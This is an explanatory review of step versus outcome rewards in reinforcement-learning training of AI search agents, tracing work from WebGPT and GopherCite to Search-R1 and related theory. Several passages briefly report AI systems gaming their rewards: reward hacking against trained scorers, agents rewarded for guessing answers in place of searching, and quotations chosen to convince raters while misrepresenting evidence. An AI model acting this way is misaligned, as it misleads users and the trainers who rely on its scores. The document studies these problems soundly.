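# Step rewards versus outcome rewards in training AI search and research agents

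## How search agents are trained and where a reward can be attached

A search agent is a language model that answers a question in rounds. It reasons in writing, sends a query to a search engine, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "deep research agents" for the more ambitious versions, which plan, use several tools and combine evidence from many sources.

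Developers mostly teach these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. The score is called the reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A step reward (many papers say "process reward") scores a single step, such as one query. Outcome rewards take little work to compute and measure what users want, but they don't show which steps caused the success or failure. Working that out is called credit assignment, and many research groups added step rewards in 2025 and 2026 in the hope of solving it.

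### The loop, and what training changes

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the common set-up. A prompt tells the model to reason whenever it gets new information, and to put any query between one pair of markers and its final answer between another. When the model closes a query, the surrounding software runs the search and pastes the top-ranked documents into the text. The model then continues writing with the question, its earlier text and all the retrieved documents in its context. The attempt ends when the model gives an answer or uses up its search budget, which is four searches by default in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

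A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt. A step, or turn, is one round of reasoning, one search or page visit, and the text it returns. Trajectories are short on the encyclopedia questions that most experiments use. The agents that Zhao and colleagues trained, for example, averaged between one and three searches. But *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment, puts agent tasks at 10 to 100 turns or more and often above 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Zhang points out that at that length, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

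Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how probable each next token is. It doesn't change the search engine or its documents. A trajectory also contains text from the search engine, which the model shouldn't be trained to produce, so trainers compute the update only over tokens the model wrote, as Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did for the early agent *Search-R1*. A reward can therefore be attached to reasoning, a query or the answer, and a reward for finding a good document has to be attached to the words that retrieved it.

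### Scoring the final answer

The strictest common outcome reward is exact match, which is 1 if the agent's answer is identical to one of the accepted reference answers and 0 otherwise. The agent's answer and the reference answers are cleaned up before they are compared. *IG-Search* (2026), by Liang, Ma and colleagues, lower-cases them and removes punctuation and articles.

The other common measure, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "New Zealand" and the agent answers "born in New Zealand", precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 0.67, while exact match gives zero. F1 penalizes wordy answers less than exact match does, but it also gives credit to some wrong answers. For example, "North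 Korea" scores 0.5 against "South Korea". *ReSearch* (2025) trained an agent on F1 plus a check that the output followed the required format.

### From rewards to advantages

Many search agents learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict from each point in the text how well the attempt will turn out. GRPO saves that expense by comparing attempts with one another. For each question the model makes a group of G attempts. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

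*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in attempts with a negative advantage, with limits on how much one update can change the model. Every token the model wrote in attempt *i* gets the same advantage, *A*ᵢ, whether it belongs to a useful query, a pointless one or the answer.

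An invented example illustrates the consequences. An agent makes four attempts to answer the question "In which country was the director of film F born?" This is a multi-hop question, which needs facts from two or more documents, with one fact leading to the next. The article on the film names the director, and the article on the director gives the country of birth. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) uses a similar question, "The director of film X was born in what city?", to illustrate a standard question set.

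| Attempt | What the agent does | Answer | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds the film's article, then the director's, and reads both correctly | Right | 1 | +1 |
| B | Finds the film's article, then guesses the country | Right | 1 | +1 |
| C | Finds both articles but misreads the second | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | Sends the same useless query twice | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5, every reward lies 0.5 away from it, and the standard deviation is therefore 0.5 as well, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. (This follows Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, who divide by G inside the standard deviation. Software that divides by G − 1 gives ±0.87, with the same signs.)

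So B's guess gets the same credit as A's careful work, and C's two good searches get the same penalty as D's useless ones. The problem looks worse when the pushes on each decision are added up. Suppose A, B and C wrote the same words up to the end of the first search, A and C also wrote the same second query, and every token counts equally. The first query then receives +1, +1 and −1, for a net push of +1, which is fine. But the decision to look up the director receives +1 from A and −1 from C, for a net push of zero, while the decision to stop and guess receives +1 from B. Training on this group therefore makes the agent slightly more likely to guess.

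One group is a tiny sample. If looking up the director leads to the right country four times in five and guessing does so one time in five, then over many groups the average training update favors looking it up. An outcome reward therefore steers the model, on average, toward whatever produces right answers more often. The difficulties are the number of attempts this averaging takes and the cases where guessing works well.

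### Questions that can be guessed

How well guessing works depends on the questions, and most experiments use the same four question sets. HotpotQA, from Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, marking the sentences that support each answer. 2WikiMultihopQA, from Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), has 192,606 questions built with templates from Wikipedia and the database Wikidata, each with the chain of facts that leads to its answer. MuSiQue, from Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, built by chaining single-hop questions and filtering out those that a model can answer with a hop missing. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, each with two hops. According to *ParallelSearch* (2025), people wrote them after reading random Wikipedia articles, and *ARBOR* (2026)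 describes them as hard for a search engine to answer directly.

MuSiQue uses filters because many earlier multi-hop questions have shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A reader is supposed to identify Kurt Vonnegut first, but only one person in the supplied paragraphs is best known for a satirical novel, so the first hop is unnecessary.

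Trivedi and colleagues also state when skipping hops works better than following them all. If a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, it gets all *k* hops right with probability at most *p*ᵏ. A shortcut straight to the last hop succeeds with some probability *r*, however many hops it skips. With *p* = 0.7 and two hops, following both works at most 49% of the time, so a shortcut with *r* above 0.49 is more likely to succeed. They meant this as a rule for building datasets, but it is also a reasonable prediction of what a model will learn from an outcome reward on a dataset that breaks the rule.

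Zhao and colleagues found many attempts like B. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia used in many of these experiments lacks gold documents (those the dataset marks as containing needed evidence) for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. An agent with only an outcome reward still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, and 831 correctly on every attempt. The other 866, roughly a tenth of the training set, produced a mixture of right and wrong answers and so contributed to the training. Some of the right answers may have come from other articles that stated the same fact, but Zhao and colleagues suspect that most were guesses from the model's memory, and rewarding those would teach the agent something other than how to search.

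### Groups that teach nothing

The 831 questions that the agent always got right had no effect. When all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when every attempt fails.

Groups in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong are common. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, a group of size G is unanimous with probability *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ. For eight attempts, that is under 1% if the model gets the question right half the time, but 66% if it gets it right 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would carry no signal. They also calculated that the average update comes within 5% of what an unlimited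 group would give after 11 attempts at a question with a 50% success rate, and after 69 at one with a 5% success rate. Search questions will have their own distribution of difficulty, but the same calculations apply.

*DAPO* (2025) deals with the waste by discarding unanimous groups and sampling more questions until the batch is full. Each update then has a full batch of useful groups, but this takes more attempts and recovers nothing from the discarded ones. Losing all-right groups is tolerable because, as *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) notes, the successful behavior is already there. All-wrong groups have no success to reinforce, and Liang and colleagues observe that they are frequent early in training and on hard multi-hop questions, when the agent most needs guidance. In a group made up entirely of attempts like C and D, any reader can see that C knows how to search and D does not,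 yet the outcome rewards are all zero.

### Putting a score on a step

A step reward can still distinguish C from D in that case. DeepSeekMath already included a version of GRPO that uses step rewards. A separate model scores each step of each attempt. The algorithm then normalizes each score by subtracting the mean of all the step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward.

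Suppose a scorer rates only searches, giving 1 to each useful one and 0 to each useless one. The four attempts contain seven searches, five of them useful, so a useful search normalizes to +0.63 and a useless one to −1.58. Each search is then credited with its own normalized score plus those of any later searches in the same attempt. C's two queries get +1.26 and +0.63, while D's get −3.16 and −1.58. This corrects the unfair treatment of C's searches. But C's misreading isn't penalized, and neither B's guess nor A's correct answer is rewarded, so a trainer who cares about answers has to keep an outcome reward as well. A's first query also gets +1.26 while B's identical query gets +0.63, because A went on to make another useful search. Summing over later steps gives early steps credit for what they make possible, but it also favors attempts with more scored steps.

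Everything here hangs on the scorer, and for search agents the scores come from four kinds of source.

The most direct way to reward a search is to give it credit for returning a gold document, which requires a dataset that marks the needed documents. A looser variant checks only whether the retrieved text contains the reference answer. Wang and colleagues use this check to score an attempt's searches as a whole. It needs no document labels, but it would give A's first search no credit, because the film's article names the director without mentioning the country of birth.

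Step rewards can also come from the model's own probabilities. After each step, the trainer measures the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. The increase since the previous step is the answer-likelihood gain, and a large gain presumably means the step brought useful information. Liang and colleagues use a related measure that compares the documents a query returned with random ones. Such scores require a reference answer and some extra computation, but no labels on documents.

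A trainer can also score steps using only final answers, by collecting more attempts. If ten attempts continue from the moment the agent has read the film's article, and those that look up the director succeed far more often than those that guess, then looking up the director deserves the credit. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between methods that branch several continuations from a shared point and methods that search independent attempts for moments when the agent was in the same situation. Both kinds estimate the step score from a sample, and the estimate improves with more attempts.

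Finally, another language model can act as judge. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), each training question comes with a list of the facts needed to answer it. A judge model marks the step where the agent first found support for each fact, and that step gets the reward. A process reward model, like the one in DeepSeekMath, is trained specifically to grade intermediate steps. Judges can assess things that no label covers, such as whether the agent's reasoning follows from the page it has just read, which is where C went wrong, but they can also misread the page.

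## How models were trained to browse, from WebGPT to the first reinforcement-trained search agents

WebGPT, OpenAI's first browsing agent, learned in 2021 from people who showed it how to browse and from people who judged its answers. Over the next few years, most of the debate about whether to reward individual steps took place in research on mathematical problem-solving, and the builders of search agents adopted its conclusions. By early 2025, several research groups were training search agents with an automatic check of the final answer instead of human demonstrations and judgments.

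### WebGPT: demonstrations, then one score for the answer

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" using a text-only web browser. At each turn the model reads a new summary that contains the question and the part of the page in view, then replies with one command. The summary is its only memory of earlier turns. The model can search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. Quoting saves the passage with the page's title and domain name. When browsing ends, the model writes a paragraph-length answer from its saved quotations.

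Training on ordinary text doesn't teach a model these commands, so the team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions in a graphical version of the browser and trained GPT-3 to predict each command the person issued. This method is called imitation, or behavior cloning, and later groups used it again with demonstrations written by models. Imitation gives the model something to copy at every step, but no information about how good the answer was.

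The WebGPT team collected around 21,500 comparisons, in which people read two answers to the same question, each with its quotations, and chose the better one. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model to score answers. A one-point lead in score means that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

WebGPT used the reward model's scores in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the imitation model makes n complete attempts and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, with no further training. In reinforcement learning, the score arrives only at the end of each attempt, and a penalty on each token discourages the model being trained from diverging from the imitation model.

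Selecting the best of many answers worked better than reinforcement learning. With the largest GPT-3, people preferred the best of 64 attempts to the imitation model's single attempt 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement-trained model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time, and combining the two methods was little better than selection alone. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

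Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why reinforcement learning did less well than selection. Selection benefits from many more attempts, and it lets the model visit many sites and judge them afterwards, which helps because the web is unpredictable. The reward model was also trained mainly on imitation models' answers, with and without selection, so reinforcement learning may have moved toward answers that the reward model scored too highly.

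The team also faced the credit assignment problem. Answering explained slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing did, although it took far fewer steps. So they followed each full attempt with 15 short ones that reused its quotations and only rewrote the answer, which roughly halved the number of samples that training needed. These short attempts gave answering its own feedback, but all the browsing commands in an attempt still shared one score.

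Nakano and colleagues had WebGPT quote its sources because judging whether a source supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true. They warned that this rewards the model for picking quotations that judges find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence. WebGPT already tended to accept a question's assumptions, and it sometimes quoted unreliable sources. For example, when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

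### GopherCite: supported answers that are false

Three months later, DeepMind's *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, which passes the user's question to Google unchanged instead of using a model trained to search. A model with 280 billion parameters then reads the results and writes a claim, a page title and a quotation. While the model is quoting, the software allows only text that occurs word for word in the page, so the model can't invent a quotation, though it can choose a misleading one.

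Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also compared answers in pairs and chose one from each. A reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs. Like the raters, it was given the quotation without the rest of the page, so quotations taken out of context were hard for either to detect.

Reinforcement learning on this reward raised the share of single answers that were both plausible and supported from 50% to 61% on Natural Questions (queries people typed into Google) and from 36% to 46% on the Reddit questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers brought the best results to 80% on the Google queries and 67% on the Reddit questions. The best system on the Google queries was again an imitation model with selection. Reinforcement learning with selection reached 75% on those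 queries, but the difference may be due to chance because there were only 115 test questions.

The system also used the scores to abstain, replying "I don't know" when its best answer scored below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers to the Google queries and more than 80% of its answers to the Reddit questions were plausible and supported. The threshold was not part of the training, which taught the model to always answer.

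Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a passage about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues partly blame the format, because GopherCite has nothing to quote in support of a true answer if no page states that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. The same problem can affect a step reward that checks the agent's text only against a retrieved page.

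### The debate in mathematics

DeepMind also ran what it called the first comprehensive comparison of step and outcome feedback on a language task. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used grade-school problems with whole-number answers. It measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when the answer was right, how often human annotators found at least one incorrect step.

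Their step-based method trained the model to imitate complete human solutions. Their outcome-based method was a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each round, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and was then trained on those with the right final answer. They also built two reward models. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The process reward model learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct, using 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake. At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions and chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model.

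| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Right answer with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
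| Imitation, then reinforcement on outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Reinforcement on final answers led to about the same number of wrong answers as imitation, and it needed only a few tokens of human labels per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But the two methods differed in the reasoning they produced. One outcome-trained solution reached the right number of face masks for two days by saying that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplying by two. Attempt B's guess is the equivalent for a search agent. The figures for faulty steps are rough. The 19.8% could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to find a mistake.

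The last two rows are the most relevant to step rewards for search agents, and they are nearly tied. The likely reason is that the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They also warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps rarely lead to the right number. A search agent that guesses when the answer is a country will be right fairly often, so a scorer trained on its outcomes is less likely to learn what a good search looks like.

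*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made a stronger case for step feedback. The OpenAI team used GPT-4 and harder, competition-style problems, and had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. When it chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, it was right on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority vote.

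The two reward models had learned from different data, so those results don't isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model trained on the same solutions. In place of human labelers, the large process reward model graded the solutions either step by step or as a whole, and a third set of labels came from checking the final answer. Reward models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment. On a hard problem most solutions contain an error somewhere, so marking a whole solution wrong adds little information, while a step label shows where it went wrong. They think Uesato and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of labels because that study used few step labels. Theorists have since examined when the advantage of step labels is real.

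But Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the solution-writing model on any of these scores. They used the scores to choose among finished solutions, which is a less demanding test of a reward model than reinforcement learning, where the solution-writing model learns to produce whatever scores well. An early phase of their data collection hinted at what can go wrong. Labelers built solutions one step at a time from steps they had judged acceptable, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that barely advanced. Rewarding each acceptable step would have meant rewarding those statements too.

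### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model at large scale without step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the first version, R1-Zero, learned through GRPO from two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts, which DeepSeek had not directly rewarded.

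The company had tried process reward models early in the project and gave three reasons for abandoning them. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since models may label steps badly and human labeling doesn't scale. And a trained reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns high scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure. Retraining the reward model in response takes more computation and complicates the training process.

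*DeepSeek-R1* adds that process reward models helped to choose among finished solutions and to guide a search for one, but that their benefit during large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the extra computation. This fits OpenAI's earlier findings, since Lightman and colleagues tested these models only for selecting solutions, and WebGPT gained more from selecting among answers than from reinforcement learning. However, the discussion includes no measurements, and DeepSeek cautions that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. The objection about reward hacking also applies to neural models that score outcomes. DeepSeek avoided all neural reward models for reasoning tasks. It used human-preference scores for general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to hacking.

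These reasons apply less well to search. A query and its results form a clearly bounded step, and where a dataset marks gold documents, a simple rule can check whether the query found one. An agent could still learn to exploit a trained scorer, however. The best-known search agents of the next few months adopted the outcome-only recipe.

### Search-R1 and the outcome-only agents

Jin and colleagues presented Search-R1 in March 2025 as an extension of R1-Zero to search. Following DeepSeek, they avoided neural reward models because language models are sensitive to the form of the reward in large-scale training and because retraining a scorer takes a lot of compute. They rewarded the model only when its final answer exactly matched the reference answer. They left out a format reward because the model already followed the required format well. They trained open Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion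 parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using a search engine that returned three passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

Jin and colleagues' most influential technical step was masking, which leaves the retrieved text out of the update. Without a mask, training on the successful attempt A would make the model more likely to produce the six Wikipedia passages it retrieved, along with its two short queries, and training on a failed attempt would make the model less likely to produce the passages retrieved there. They apply the same mask to the penalty for drifting from the original model. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% exact match over seven question sets with the mask and 34.3% without it.

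The table compares Search-R1 with simpler methods. "Base" models are trained only to predict text, while "instruct" models are also trained to follow instructions.

| Model and method | Average of seven sets | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, answer from memory | 18.1% | 18.3% | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| 7B, retrieve once, then answer | 30.4% | 29.9% | 5.8% | 20.8% |
| 7B base, reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 29.6% |
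| 7B base, Search-R1 | 43.1% | 43.3% | 19.6% | 43.2% |
| 3B, retrieve once, then answer | 27.0% | 25.5% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 3B base, Search-R1 | 30.3% | 28.4% | 4.9% | 8.8% |
| 3B instruct, Search-R1 | 32.5% | 32.4% | 10.3% | 26.4% |

These scores are now dated, but they showed that a right-or-wrong check was enough to teach a small model to search. The 7B base model made more searches as training went on, although it was not directly rewarded for searching. The 3B base model did much worse. On MuSiQue and Bamboogle it barely did better than a single retrieval, perhaps because it so rarely completed a chain of searches that the reward had little to reinforce. The 3B instruct model did better on both.

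The choice of algorithm also mattered. Jin and colleagues mainly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has a second network that can give tokens in the same attempt different advantages even when the only reward comes at the end. The 7B base model averaged 43.1% with PPO and 35.0% with GRPO, but the 7B instruct model did slightly better with GRPO, 39.6% to 38.5%. These mixed results don't establish that PPO's finer advantages caused the base model's higher score. GRPO also learned faster but became unstable in long runs.

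Jin and colleagues did not test the same agent with a step reward, so their results can't show whether one would have helped. Comparing agents from WebGPT to Search-R1 can't show this either, because the models, questions, search tools and algorithms changed along with the reward. Adding a mask or changing the algorithm alone moved the 7B base model's average by eight or nine points, so a later agent may beat Search-R1's published score by that much for reasons unrelated to its reward.

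Other groups reached similar designs at almost the same time. *R1-Searcher* (2025) used two stages of outcome-based reinforcement learning to teach a model to call a search engine, with no demonstrations. *ReSearch* also gave its model no reasoning steps to imitate, and cited DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that rule-based rewards could produce sophisticated reasoning. WebGPT had needed thousands of human demonstrations to get started, but by 2025 a prompt explaining the format could replace them, presumably because the underlying models followed instructions better and the new agents had far fewer commands to learn.

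These agents mostly trained on fixed collections of text. *DeepResearcher* (April 2025) moved the training to the live web, where its developers had to handle limits on search requests, slow connections, sites that block automated visitors and pages hard to convert into text. The paper reports that the trained agent made plans, checked answers against several sources, changed direction when a search failed and admitted when it couldn't find an exact answer. This last behavior is surprising if the training rewarded only correct answers, because admitting ignorance would then earn no more than a wrong guess.

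The live web also makes credit assignment harder. If a page fails to load and the agent answers wrongly, an outcome reward penalizes the good queries that led to the page. *LiteResearcher* (2026) named the noise and instability of the real web as the main obstacle to training research agents at scale, and built a simulated web for training with a structure modeled on the real one.

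## What mathematical results say about step and outcome feedback

Published search agents differ in too many ways to show what step rewards contribute. Theorists can instead study how many more attempts a learner would need if it saw only the total reward of each attempt, rather than the reward of every step, and made the best possible use of its data. Under fairly standard conditions, the increase is manageable. But some of these conditions fit search agents badly, and for some problems the increase is enormous.

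### Learning from totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two learners that must each find a good policy from a fixed set of recorded attempts. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model agent's policy is the model itself. Each attempt has H steps, where H is the horizon. Each step earns a true reward that depends on the state (the situation the agent was in) and the action it took. One learner is given the reward for every step, while the other is given only the sum for each attempt.

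The learner with only totals looks for a function that gives each state and action a reward, such that these rewards add up as nearly as possible to the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards with this function and runs any algorithm that needs them. The risk is that the function fits the recorded attempts but misjudges a new policy. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor, the error in a policy's predicted total is at most

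H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R| / δ) / n )

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, and |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one. The concentrability coefficient C measures how well the recorded attempts cover what the new policy does. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of state and action, of the probability that the new policy reaches the pair to the probability that the old policy did. If the old policy looked up the film's director in 20% of attempts and the new one does so in 80%, that step has a ratio of 4.

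Covering single steps is enough. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same state, arriving and leaving by different routes, so errors that cancel on one combination of routes show up on another. The result is surprising because a function that scores the first search 0.3 too high and the second 0.3 too low still matches every total, which suggests that the learner needs coverage of whole trajectories. Coverage ratios for whole trajectories multiply across steps, so a ratio of 3 at every step becomes 81 after four steps and about 10¹⁹ after 40.

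So learning from totals is at most polynomially harder, meaning that the extra data needed grows as a fixed power of H, not exponentially. The increase can still be large. The error term grows as H^1.5 and shrinks as 1/√n, so holding it constant requires n to grow as H³. Going from 4 steps to 40 can multiply the data this bound requires by 1,000, even if C stays the same.

This is an upper bound, though, so that much data is sufficient, but a learner may need much less. Jia and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm, ARMOR, to work from total rewards, and their guarantee for the adapted version requires H³ times as much data as the original's guarantee with step rewards. They suspect the difference comes from their central lemma and leave open whether a better proof could remove it.

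A bigger problem for search agents is what counts as a state. A language model chooses its next token from everything in its context, so its state is the whole transcript, and two attempts that have diverged can never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then reduces to trajectory coverage, whose ratios grow very large. The usual guarantees for step rewards depend on the same coefficient, so step rewards don't regain an advantage. The guarantees for both kinds of reward are weak unless one can treat different transcripts as equivalent, for example when two agents have read the same articles in a different order.

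The theorem also doesn't describe GRPO, which doesn't divide a total among steps. Jia and colleagues conclude that the totals contain enough information, so any practical advantage of step feedback probably comes from limitations of the algorithms. Step rewards could still be very useful to someone who has to train with GRPO.

### Which step scores are safe to maximize

This theorem fits search awkwardly. If the trainer cares only about a right answer, the true reward of every step before the answer is zero, so seeing the rewards separately adds nothing to seeing the total. The step rewards that developers actually use instead estimate how much a step helped. Jia and colleagues have a second result about scores of this kind.

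Take some policy μ, such as the current agent. The value of a state is the average reward μ goes on to earn from there. The Q-value of an action is the average reward if the agent takes that action and then follows μ. The advantage is the Q-value minus the value, or how much better the action is than what μ does on average. (GRPO's advantage is a cruder version, which compares whole attempts.)

Suppose the agent in the running example has read the film's article. Half the time it looks up the director, which leads to the right country 80% of the time. Otherwise it guesses, and is right 20% of the time. The value at this point is therefore 0.5, and the attempts score as follows.

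| Attempt | Choice after the film's article | Advantage of the choice | Advantage of the answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks up the director, reads correctly | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| B | Guesses correctly | −0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| C | Looks up the director, misreads | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

C now gets credit for its second search and a penalty for its misreading, and B gets a penalty for deciding to guess. B's lucky answer still earns +0.8, but wrong guesses earn −0.2 and are four times as common, so guessed answers average zero.

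Each sum is the outcome reward minus 0.5, which is why advantages are safe. For any policy, the expected sum of μ's advantages equals that policy's expected reward minus μ's own. Since μ's expected reward is constant, a policy that maximizes this sum also maximizes the true reward. This holds even for a bad μ, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores are informative. If μ almost never succeeds, nearly every step before the answer has an advantage close to zero.

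Q-values lack this property. The proof by Jia and colleagues uses a two-step problem, retold here as a search. The agent opens either a technical archive or an encyclopedia, then reads thoroughly or skims. In the archive, thorough reading earns 1 and skimming earns 0. In the encyclopedia, thorough reading earns 2/3 and skimming earns 1/2. The current agent opens the archive and skims, and it would also skim the encyclopedia.

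| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, read thoroughly | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Encyclopedia, read thoroughly | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent trained to maximize the sum of Q-values picks the encyclopedia and loses a third of the available reward. A Q-value already includes the reward the agent expects from later steps, so adding Q-values counts the same expected reward more than once. A trainer makes this mistake by scoring each step by its estimated chance of eventual success and adding up the scores. Subtracting from each score the estimated chance of success just before that step fixes the problem.

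### Problems where totals are much worse

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie assume recorded data, but search agents generate new attempts as they learn, so they also have to explore. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. To get within ε of the best policy, its algorithm needs a number of attempts proportional to H³/ε², multiplied by a measure of how varied the reachable states are and another of how complicated the reward and value functions can be. This is only about H times as many attempts as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

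But Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on d unknown numbers, in which learning from totals takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards. With step rewards, existing algorithms need around d²/ε² attempts. With only the total, any algorithm needs a number that grows exponentially in d. If all the constants were 1, then for d = 50 step rewards would require thousands of attempts and totals more than 10²¹. They show that learning from totals here is as hard as a known problem in which the payoff is flat almost everywhere, so failed attempts give hardly any hint of where to look next. The step-reward algorithms work because they use the simple form of each step's reward, which the total obscures.

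This is a worst case built to be hard, and nobody has shown that search questions resemble it. Still, the reward is also flat on a hard question where every attempt scores zero.

Chen and colleagues warn against fitting a reward function to past totals and then exploring with it, although a similar method works on recorded data. The fitted function can steer the learner away from attempts that would expose the function's mistakes, and in the worst case no amount of further data helps. Their algorithm instead revises its reward function and value estimates together, favoring optimistic combinations that fit the data. Training a step scorer on an agent's early attempts and then freezing it carries a similar risk.

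Guo (2026) proves a smaller gap in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, for training a verifier, a model that judges whether a chain of n reasoning steps reaches the right answer. Training with outcome labels requires on the order of n/log n times as many examples as training with step labels. If the leading constant is 1, that is 6.7 times as many examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

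The ratio holds only if two models can give the same distribution of final answers while reasoning differently, a condition Guo calls chain non-redundancy. A search agent that looks things up and one that guesses could easily meet this condition. The proof uses n models that are equally successful overall, each unusually error-prone at a different step. Step labels show the weak step directly, while a learner with only outcomes has to search for it.

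The two error bounds in Guo's theorem differ only in their logarithms, so they don't by themselves imply a ratio of exactly n/log n. The experiments give the ratio more support. On competition mathematics, with chains averaging 14.3 steps, Guo measured a ratio of 4.8, against a prediction of 5.4 for perfect step labels and 4.1 for labels with realistic errors. Guo also asserts that the saving carries over directly to reinforcement learning with step rewards, but the theorem is about training judges and doesn't establish that.

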